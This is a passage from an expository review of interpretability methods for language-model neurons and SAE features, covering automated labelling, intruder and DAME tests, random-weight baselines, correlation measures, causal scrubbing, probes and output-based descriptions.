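The automatic descriptions did better with both simulators, and the differences were statistically significant. The gap was 0.06 with the fine-tuned simulator and 0.04 with the general-purpose model. But the fine-tuned simulator had learned from descriptions written by a similar automatic system, which may have given the automatic descriptions an advantage.

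These scores measure how well a description predicts activations on 25 passages: 20 top examples and five random ones. A description scores well if it identifies which tokens activate the neuron in its top examples and doesn't predict activation on unrelated text. Weak activations have little influence on the score, as do near misses, where text fits the description but doesn't activate the neuron. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a model can replace a person at describing top examples, but it provides little evidence about whether either description is right for the rest of the neuron's activity.

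Choi and colleagues acknowledge this. They sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to explain depended on activations below the range the descriptions cover. They also found that some neurons with "bible" descriptions were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

However, people can't label as many neurons as an automatic system can. The annotator took about 3.6 minutes per neuron, including revisions. At that pace, labelling one sign of every neuron in the model would take about 27,500 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. The automatic system labelled both signs for about \$21,000.

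### Tests that need no label

A label can score low because the unit has no clear theme or because the label is poor. To tell these causes apart, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described two tests in which Claude predicts a unit's behaviour directly from its examples.

In the sort test, Claude reads the top examples of two features and one further passage, and decides which feature the passage is more likely to activate. In the contrastive test, Claude reads a feature's top examples and two closely matched sentences, which a model has written so that only one involves a particular concept. The feature is active on only one of the sentences, and Claude has to pick which. This directly tests for features that stay inactive on some examples of their apparent concept, which the researchers had often seen. For example, a "flower" feature might activate on the description of one flower but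 not another.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, gave a similar test to both people and models. The rater sees five short passages and has to find the intruder. Four of the passages activate the unit, and all come from the same decile of its activations. The intruder activates other units but not this one. The four passages have their activating tokens marked, and the intruder has random tokens marked. Guessing is right 20% of the time.

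The two authors did the human rating themselves, on 105 SAE features from a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the highest deciles. If they guessed whenever they did not know, they knew the answer in about 55% and 73% of cases:

$$\text{known} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.2}{0.8}$$

A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Accuracy fell at lower activations but stayed well above chance, so weak activations of these features are not just noise.

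Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each feature tracked human accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.83. People usually did a little better, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on patterns too obscure for a human reader. In a comparison on 56 features, four strong models had correlations of 0.76 to 0.83 with the human scores, while Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.52.

The human scores are rough, because a person saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature. Someone who scores 64% on 15 sets could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 39% to 83%. Random errors usually weaken a correlation, so the real correlation may be higher than 0.83. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two people's scores correlated with each other at 0.87, but with only three to five sets per feature.

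Paulo and Belrose also found that scores from the label-based tests correlated with the human intruder scores, at 0.77 for fuzzing but only 0.48 for detection. The correlation may be lower for detection because that test hides which tokens are active, while the people could see them.

A good score on the intruder test doesn't show that a unit responds to a single concept. Suppose a unit responds equally often to law and to Korean text, and the rater always recognises both. If two of the four passages are about law and two are in Korean, the intruder is still the only one without a partner. If three are about law and one is in Korean, the rater has to guess between the Korean passage and the intruder. With $k$ standing for the number of law passages out of four, the expected accuracy is

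$$P(k = 0, 2, 4) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(k = 1, 3) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 75\%$$

That is above the human average. A unit with four equally common themes would still score about 46%. The test is better at finding units with no recognisable theme than at distinguishing units with one theme from units with two.

A neuron that fires strongly on snow and weakly on dogs could also get a perfect score, because all four passages come from the same decile and each decile is coherent by itself. Paulo and Belrose therefore ran a variant in which all five passages activate the unit but one comes from a different decile. If a unit detected only one concept, its deciles would look alike and accuracy would stay near 20%.

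In this test on 3,700 features, Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time when four passages came from the highest decile and the intruder came from the lowest. When the deciles were swapped, it was right only about 13% of the time. A passage that activates a feature strongly is probably the clearest example of the theme, so it doesn't look out of place among weaker ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features are not simple on-or-off detectors of one concept. They also found no clear evidence that the features measure the degree of something, since accuracy should then have been similar in both directions.

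### Ranking examples by strength

Zhang and Wang propose DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation), a more demanding test that again uses a label. They divide the inputs into low, medium and high groups by quantiles of the unit's own activations. Each question has one example from each group, and a language model must use only the label to rank the three by activation. The score is the fraction of questions ranked completely correctly. Random guessing would score one in six on average.

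They designed it to fix two faults in earlier tests. Yes-or-no tests on random text can miss rare themes. If a feature fires on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, and both are rare, a random sample may contain neither, and the label "Socrates" would then appear perfect. Tests that divide activations into ranges set at fixed fractions of the maximum have the outlier problem. Quantile groups ensure that every question includes a high, medium and low example, however rare the feature is.

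For each of 80 artificial features, Zhang and Wang compared a correct description with one that swapped the high and medium activation levels. DAME gave the correct description the better score for all 80 features, prediction in fixed steps for 67, and yes-or-no scoring for at most 22. Yes-or-no scoring was bound to do poorly because the swap doesn't change when the feature fires.

Using DAME, the researchers found that the features with the largest share of total activation are harder to interpret. Across more than 600 SAEs, the top quarter of features by this share scored 61.8%, and the rest 64.1%. The gap is small, and about a third of the SAEs did not show it. But it persisted when the researchers varied explanation length, matched features by how often they fire, and, on six of the SAEs, changed the models that wrote and judged the explanations.

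A unit with more than one theme can still get a high DAME score. For example, "snow strongly, dogs weakly" is a good description of a polysemantic neuron, and a judge could use it to rank examples correctly. A unit that responds to a single concept with randomly varying strength would score poorly even with the right label, because no description could predict how its examples rank. DAME tests whether a label predicts how strongly the unit fires, so it is a useful check on labels from top examples but not a direct measure of monosemanticity. The judge is a language model, and Zhang and Wang accept that its limits affect the scores.

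### Similar scores from models with random weights

All these tests assume that a theme in a unit's firings reflects something the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training, and others had random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing.

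In many settings, the scores for random models were similar to those for trained ones, especially among larger models. The researchers also ran a trained model in which each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared. Those scores were close to chance, so the test does give low scores when the input has no consistent structure.

Even in a random network, the token "nature" starts from the same embedding each time, and random weights turn similar inputs into similar activations. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that fires on "nature", and the label "nature" will be correct. The pattern comes from the text and the network's basic structure, not from anything the network has learned.

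Features from trained and random models differed in ways that the scores did not show. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, which fits the idea that these layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it stayed lower, and many features responded to only one or a few tokens.

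In an appendix to their 2023 Anthropic study, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, trained an SAE on the shuffled model, and had Claude predict the activations of its features. These features had a higher median score than the trained model's, because more of them responded to a single token, which makes prediction easy. Among features that responded to more than one token, those from the trained model scored higher. Heap and colleagues cite the study as having found that automated scores separate trained from random one-layer models, but these results only partly support that claim.

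The human ratings did favour the trained model, partly because the rubric included the tokens that each feature promotes. In the model with shuffled weights, those tokens are unrelated to the text on which the feature fires, so the features got no points for them. A person who rated only the text on which a feature fires would not have had this information.

A high score therefore shows that somebody can describe when a unit fires, but not that the model learned what the unit does. These experiments used SAE features, and neurons in a random network may well be harder to label because they haven't been trained to fire rarely. Still, the SoLU instructions gave the word "apple" as an example of a good category, and random networks produce single-word themes more easily than any other kind. The SoLU experiment did not include an untrained model for comparison, so we can't tell how many of its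 passes came from learning.

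## Measures computed on every token, and tests of cause

Brian Huang objected that raters neglect how strongly a neuron fires and read too few tokens. He proposed replacing most of the reading with calculations over a large random sample of text. He found that even promising neurons in GPT-2 small occasionally fired on unrelated tokens, so he tried to measure how specific a neuron is to one concept instead of deciding whether it is monosemantic.

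### Histograms of activations

A histogram shows how many tokens fall into each range of a neuron's activation. Huang expected a monosemantic neuron to stay close to zero on most tokens and reach high values on a few. But most of the first 50 neurons in the model's first MLP layer had activations that were either positive on every token or negative on every token, and Huang concluded that these neurons could not be monosemantic.

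That conclusion assumes that a monosemantic neuron's activation must be near zero on most tokens. Suppose a neuron's activation is 9 on legal words and 5 on everything else. Its histogram has nothing near zero, but the neuron separates legal words from the rest perfectly. The constant 5 only adds the same vector to the model's hidden state at every token.

A histogram can't confirm that a neuron is monosemantic either, because it discards the tokens. A neuron that fires on 50 legal words and 50 Korean ones can have the same histogram as one that fires on 100 legal words. Fereidouni and colleagues avoided this by plotting a separate distribution for each concept. For each of four parts of speech, they also listed the 80 numbers in Gemma 2 2B's hidden state with the highest average activation. The four lists overlapped by about 38%, compared with about 18% for the smaller of two SAEs. Units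 that are always on, like those Huang found, would produce this kind of overlap.

### Correlation with an ideal neuron

Huang's second method starts with a concept and a list of the tokens that belong to it. An ideal neuron for the concept would give 1 on every listed token and 0 on every other token. Huang computed the correlation between this ideal and each real neuron over a large random sample of text. This is the measure from the Mechanical Turk study, with a token list in place of workers' labels. For activations $a_t$ and ideal values $c_t$ on $N$ tokens, a form that is easier to work by hand is

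$$\rho = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_t a_t c_t - \bar a\,\bar c}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

where bars mark averages and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation.

Take 1,000 tokens, 100 of them on the list, so that $\bar c = 0.1$ and $\sigma_c = 0.3$. Here are two invented neurons:

| | Narrow neuron | Broad neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on | 20 listed tokens, at 10 | all 100 listed tokens and 100 others, at 1 |
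| Average activation $\bar a$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average of $a_t c_t$ | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Top of the fraction | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| $\sigma_a$ | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| **Correlation** | **0.43** | **0.67** |
| Explained share of firings | 100% | 50% |
| Response rate | 20% | 100% |

The narrow neuron passes the 80% rule and the broad one fails, but the broad one has the higher correlation. This has nothing to do with the narrow neuron's greater strength, because multiplying all of a neuron's activations by ten leaves the correlation unchanged. The narrow neuron scores lower because it is silent on 80 of the listed tokens. For a neuron that is either off or on at one fixed strength, if both its firings and the concept are rare,

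$$\rho \approx \sqrt{\text{explained share} \times \text{response rate}}$$

which gives 0.45 and 0.71 here. Correlation therefore corrects the hand label's neglect of silent cases.

Strength does matter when it varies from token to token, as three more neurons on the same text show:

| Neuron | Explained share | Response rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on all listed tokens, 1 on 200 others | 33% | 100% | 0.99 |
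| 10 on half of the listed tokens, 1 on the other half | 100% | 100% | 0.76 |
| 1 on 80 listed tokens, all of them "of", "in" or "to" | 100% | 80% | 0.88 |

The first neuron's weak unrelated firings barely lower its correlation, although they make up two thirds of its firings. The second neuron fires on every listed token and on nothing else, but the uneven strength of its firings lowers its correlation. Huang calls the measure highly imperfect because a real neuron's activations on its concept will not all be 1. A uniform value other than 1 would not lower the score, but uneven values do.

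The third neuron scores 0.88 even though it misses every preposition except three very common ones. A computer can process far more text than a rater can read, but rare tokens still barely affect the score.

A token list also ignores context. "To" is a preposition in "to London" but not in "to run", so any list of prepositions misclassifies one of them. If the list includes "to", a neuron that fires on the word only when it is a preposition will score lower than one that fires on it regardless of use. Huang restricts the method to concepts that don't depend on context, which excludes most subjects, such as law.

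Correlation is still in use, and was one of the three best measures when Oikarinen and colleagues tested measures on neurons whose correct label is known. *MedSAE* (2025) correlates each SAE feature in a medical model with a set of medical findings, then computes the entropy of these correlations, which is low if one finding dominates. This avoids having to pick a concept for each feature in advance, but it can't detect concepts outside the set. A feature that responded to one finding and also to a particular make of scanner would still look monosemantic.

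### Causal scrubbing on ten preposition neurons

A neuron's activation can correlate with prepositions without the model using that correlation. To test whether the model uses it, Huang applied a method from *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The researcher states a hypothesis about what information each part of a model carries, then replaces a part's activation with its activation on another input for which that information is the same. If the hypothesis is right, the model's behaviour should not change.

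Huang took the ten neurons in GPT-2 small that correlated best with prepositions and ran 10,000 random samples from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, each nine tokens long. He compared three versions of the model:

1. **Original.** The neuron works as usual.
2. **Scrubbed.** At each position, the neuron gets its activation from a different text. If the original token is on the preposition list, the token at that position in the other text is too. If the original token is not on the list, neither is the other one.
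3. **Random.** The neuron gets its activations from a random text, whatever tokens it contains.

Redwood Research prefers swaps like these to setting an activation to zero. If a neuron is always on, the rest of the model normally never receives a zero from it, so the model might fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

Huang first measured the model's loss, which depends on the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. He calculated how much of the random version's change in loss the scrubbed version undid:

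$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

This percentage was positive for all ten neurons, but it varied widely and did not follow the ranking by correlation. For two neurons, the random swap improved the model. If the loss goes from 4.00 to 3.98 with random swaps and to 3.99 with scrubbing, the formula gives 50%, even though the model does worse with scrubbing than with random swaps.

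Average loss can also hide large changes. Suppose the model gives the correct next token a probability of 40% in each of two texts, and a swap changes these to 80% and 20%. The average loss is 0.92 before and after.

Huang then switched to KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If the original model gives token $v$ the probability $P(v)$ and the altered model gives it $Q(v)$, then

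$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

This is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, so changes in opposite directions can't cancel out. In the example, if only two tokens are possible, the divergences are 0.38 and 0.10.

By this measure, scrubbing changed the output significantly less than random swapping for all ten neurons. The three neurons that correlated most strongly with prepositions also recovered the largest percentages. Huang thinks the relationship is too noisy, and ten neurons too few, to show that the percentage rises with correlation.

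The consistent direction is less informative than it looks, because it probably follows from how Huang chose the neurons. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in activation. If all tokens were equally sensitive to the neuron, the average damage from random swaps would be proportional to the total variance of its activations. The damage from scrubbing would be proportional to the variance that remains within the two classes, so

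$$\text{recovered} \approx 1 - \frac{\text{variance within classes}}{\text{total variance}} = \rho^2$$

The narrow neuron would recover 18% and the broad one 44%. Any neuron that correlates with the list would recover something, and the most strongly correlated neurons would recover the most. The experiment would be more informative if some neurons recovered far more or less than $\rho^2$, since that would show the model is especially sensitive to the neuron on certain tokens.

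Huang suggests that KL divergence might measure how much of a neuron's information concerns one concept, since a perfectly monosemantic neuron would have a divergence of zero. But the divergence is zero only if the neuron's activation is constant within each class. The neuron that gives 10 on half of the listed tokens and 1 on the other half would recover about 57% by the same estimate, even though its explained share and response rate are perfect.

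The experiment also covers only one concept and ten of the model's roughly 37,000 MLP neurons, and nine tokens give a neuron little context to respond to.

### When scrubbing accepts a false hypothesis

Redwood Research warns that causal scrubbing can pass a hypothesis that is false in important ways. The method can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data, and it has difficulty distinguishing two that usually do. A neuron that responds to short, common words could therefore score well when tested as a preposition neuron.

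An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a hypothetical model that is asked to guess a binary digit it cannot work out. In easy rounds, a correct guess scores 2 and a wrong one scores −1. In hard rounds, the scores are 10 and −20. Declining always scores 0. The model guesses in easy rounds and declines in hard ones, so it averages 0.25.

Suppose a researcher believes that the model outputs the correct digit in hard rounds. Scrubbing treats a hard round as equivalent to any easy round in which the model outputs that digit. It makes such a swap half of the time, and the model then scores 10 points on the hard round, which raises the average score to about 2.6. A researcher who expects scrubbing to leave performance unchanged would notice a jump this large, but a smaller gain could offset the loss from a real error elsewhere in the hypothesis.

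In a discussion below the appendix, a reader proposed comparing the model's outputs, rather than its loss, before and after scrubbing, much as Huang did. The person who replied agreed that this would produce fewer false passes but raised two problems. First, the hypothesis would also have to explain noise in the outputs that nobody cares about. Second, parts of a model can still cancel out. If a model computes $\sin x + \sin x - \sin x$, a hypothesis that mentions only one $\sin x$ matches the output exactly but misses the other two parts.

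The method does reject some plausible hypotheses. Redwood Research tested an account of induction heads, parts of attention layers that help a model continue repeated sequences. A simple version of the account recovered 35% of the model's performance, and a more complicated one recovered 86%. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that such negative results had led the team to abandon interpretability research. Shlegeris now doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of realistic models, and recommends judging methods by how well they do on practical tasks.

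### Classifying text from a single neuron

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a 2023 paper by Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the text from a model's activations. With a single neuron, the probe estimates

$$P(\text{concept} \mid a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(wa+b)}}$$

where $a$ is the activation and training sets $w$ and $b$. Predicting the concept whenever this exceeds one half amounts to putting a threshold on the activation. The researchers tested over 100 properties, such as a text's language or a word's part of speech, in seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored each probe by its F1 score on text it had not seen in training.

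In one experiment, researchers looked for neurons that fire on a compound term such as "social security" but not on either word in other combinations, and found many that did so almost perfectly. In a much wider corpus, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Testing a neuron on near misses, such as one of the words in a different phrase, is a good way to reveal that a label is too broad, but it doesn't show whether the neuron also responds to a second, unrelated concept.

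Other neurons seemed genuinely monosemantic, including one for French text. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed a French neuron at zero in the smallest model, the loss on French text rose by 8% on average. In the largest model, which has over 40 times as many neurons, it rose by only 0.2%. Loss on other text hardly changed, as expected, since the neuron is almost inactive there.

The researchers still say it is extremely difficult to prove that the French neuron is monosemantic. Somebody would have to define "French" and then check billions of tokens against the definition. The neuron also fires on French names in text in other languages, and many neurons for programming languages don't fire on comments in the code. These neurons may be responding to slightly different concepts from the ones people have in mind. A very rare second concept is even harder to detect, because it barely affects any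 average. To find one, a person has to read the neuron's top examples from the kinds of text where the supposed concept should be absent.

A good F1 score can mislead. A neuron labelled as responding to the titles of scientific papers scored above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its firings in the raw counts. As with detection tests, a dataset can produce such a score if the concept is much more common in it than in ordinary text. The researchers read the other firings and found that they were on section titles, so the label was too narrow.

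### Swapping activations to change the answer

Besides testing GPT-4's labels on sentences that fit them, Jing Huang and colleagues tested whether the labelled neurons affect the model's answers. They chose tasks that the model solves perfectly and whose answers depend on the labelled concept. For example, the model should continue "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They then ran the same sentence but replaced the neuron's activation with its activation from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change to 2001.

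They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer in this way, so they swapped groups of neurons. They ranked the neurons in three ways: by GPT-4's confidence that a label in the concept's family was right, at random, and by how strongly each neuron's activation tracked the relevant tokens. The tasks involved numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, which cover about 80,000 of the GPT-4 labels.

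Groups chosen by GPT-4's labels did about as well as random groups, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. Groups chosen by activation did far better than either. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons ranked by activation accounted for 80% of the effect. This somewhat supports Brian Huang's use of correlation to find candidates, although the ranking had an advantage because it used activations on the test inputs.

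The negative result for single neurons doesn't show that their labels are wrong. An ideal neuron for "years" gives 1 on both 2023 and 2000, so swapping one activation for the other changes nothing. That would count in favour of the label under causal scrubbing, but it counts as a failure in the year task, where the neuron has to encode which year it is. The failure is therefore evidence against a stronger claim than people usually make when they label a neuron by hand.

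The researchers trained probes to predict whether a concept was present from the activations of several neurons. A probe trained on 16 neurons with matching labels had an F1 score of 0.73, but one trained on 16 random neurons reached 0.69. A good classifier built from many neurons is therefore little evidence that their individual labels are right.

### Describing what a neuron does to the output

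A label can also describe what a unit makes the model more likely to write. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that fires mainly on text about business competition and makes words about war more likely. The two descriptions together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

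They describe outputs in two ways. **VocabProj** (vocabulary projection) uses only the weights. It takes the vector $v$ that the unit adds to the hidden state and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the model's final hidden state into scores for the next token. **TokenChange** is an experiment. The researchers force the unit to a high activation on 32 random prompts and record which tokens' scores change most. In both methods, a language model then writes a description from the list of tokens.

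The researchers used two tests to compare these labels with labels based on top examples. In the input test, a model writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the label passes if the unit's average activation is higher on the first five. In the output test, a judge reads three sets of text that the unit's model wrote, one while the researchers amplified the unit and two while they amplified other units. The judge then picks the set that fits the label, and would be right a third of the time by guessing.

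Labels based on top examples did better on the input test than labels based on outputs. For MLP neurons in a version of Llama 3.1 8B, they passed 86% of the time, compared with 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. A random label should pass about half the time, and a single strong firing among the five sentences can be enough to pass, so 86% is less impressive than it sounds. The output-based labels generally did better on the output test, and combining both kinds of evidence usually worked best overall.

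Even so, units in MLP layers scored only about 45% to 50% on the output test, compared with about 66% for units of the hidden state that passes between layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that units in MLP layers may be harder to steer because each layer changes the hidden state only gradually.

They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 SAE features:

| Relation between the labels | Share of features |
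|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Two aspects that add up to a fuller description | 23% |
| Output label is a more general version of the input label | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

The sample contained only features whose labels passed both tests, so it probably makes the two kinds of label look more compatible than they usually are.

Output descriptions can also help when a unit never fires on the available text. The researchers took 1,850 SAE features that a public database lists as dead and wrote prompts based on the tokens each one promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the hidden state and 9% of those in MLP layers. In 73% of the successful cases, a start-of-text marker and one other token were enough, so trying every token in the vocabulary should have found many of these features too.

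These methods also have limits. A list of tokens poorly describes a neuron that tracks position in the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not distinguish between promoting a concept and suppressing it, which matters for neurons like the OPT neuron that detects "title" and makes the word less likely.

VocabProj also leaves out everything later layers do. Liu and colleagues find that it comes closer to the real effect in deep layers, but that in middle layers neither it nor the activating text describes the effect reliably. They therefore measure the effect only in contexts where the feature already fires. Context matters because amplifying the same unit can have different effects in different prompts, sometimes the opposite of the intended one, according to earlier work cited in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026).

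### What people still have to choose

| Method | Accounts for firing strength | Includes cases where the neuron is silent | Tests the effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | yes | yes, but without a concept | no |
| Correlation | yes | yes | no |
| Causal scrubbing | yes | yes | yes |
| Single-neuron probe | only through a threshold | if the dataset has them | no |
| Swap to change the answer | yes | depends on the task | yes |
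| Output description | no | no | yes |

All of these methods can use far more tokens than a rater could read. Except for VocabProj, which needs no text, their results still depend on the text or prompts the researcher runs, so a narrow corpus can skew them as it skews a person's judgement.

Most of them also need somebody to define the concept first. With probes, the main choice is which negative examples to include. Gurnee and colleagues describe a search for a "politician" neuron. If the dataset contains only people's names, the probe may find a neuron for politics in general, because nothing in the data separates politicians from politics. If it contains politicians' names and random tokens, the probe may find a neuron for people. A researcher has to anticipate the likely wrong answers to build a dataset that excludes them.

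Computing a correlation from a written label also requires someone to decide which tokens the label covers, and the result depends on that decision. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to". Another reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and Jing Huang and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether this includes question marks.

Such choices affect whether a neuron is judged to respond to one concept. For this reason, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) does not assume a fixed formal definition of monosemanticity when it studies how selectivity changes as models grow.

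For a single neuron, the result can depend on which list of words the researcher chooses. If the narrow neuron's 20 firings fall on every "over" and "under" in the text and on no other words, its correlation with prepositions is 0.43, but its correlation with a list of those two words is 1. The shorter list is probably the better label. But a researcher who keeps editing the list until the correlation rises is searching for a label that works, as the SoLU raters did, and needs to test that label on new text.
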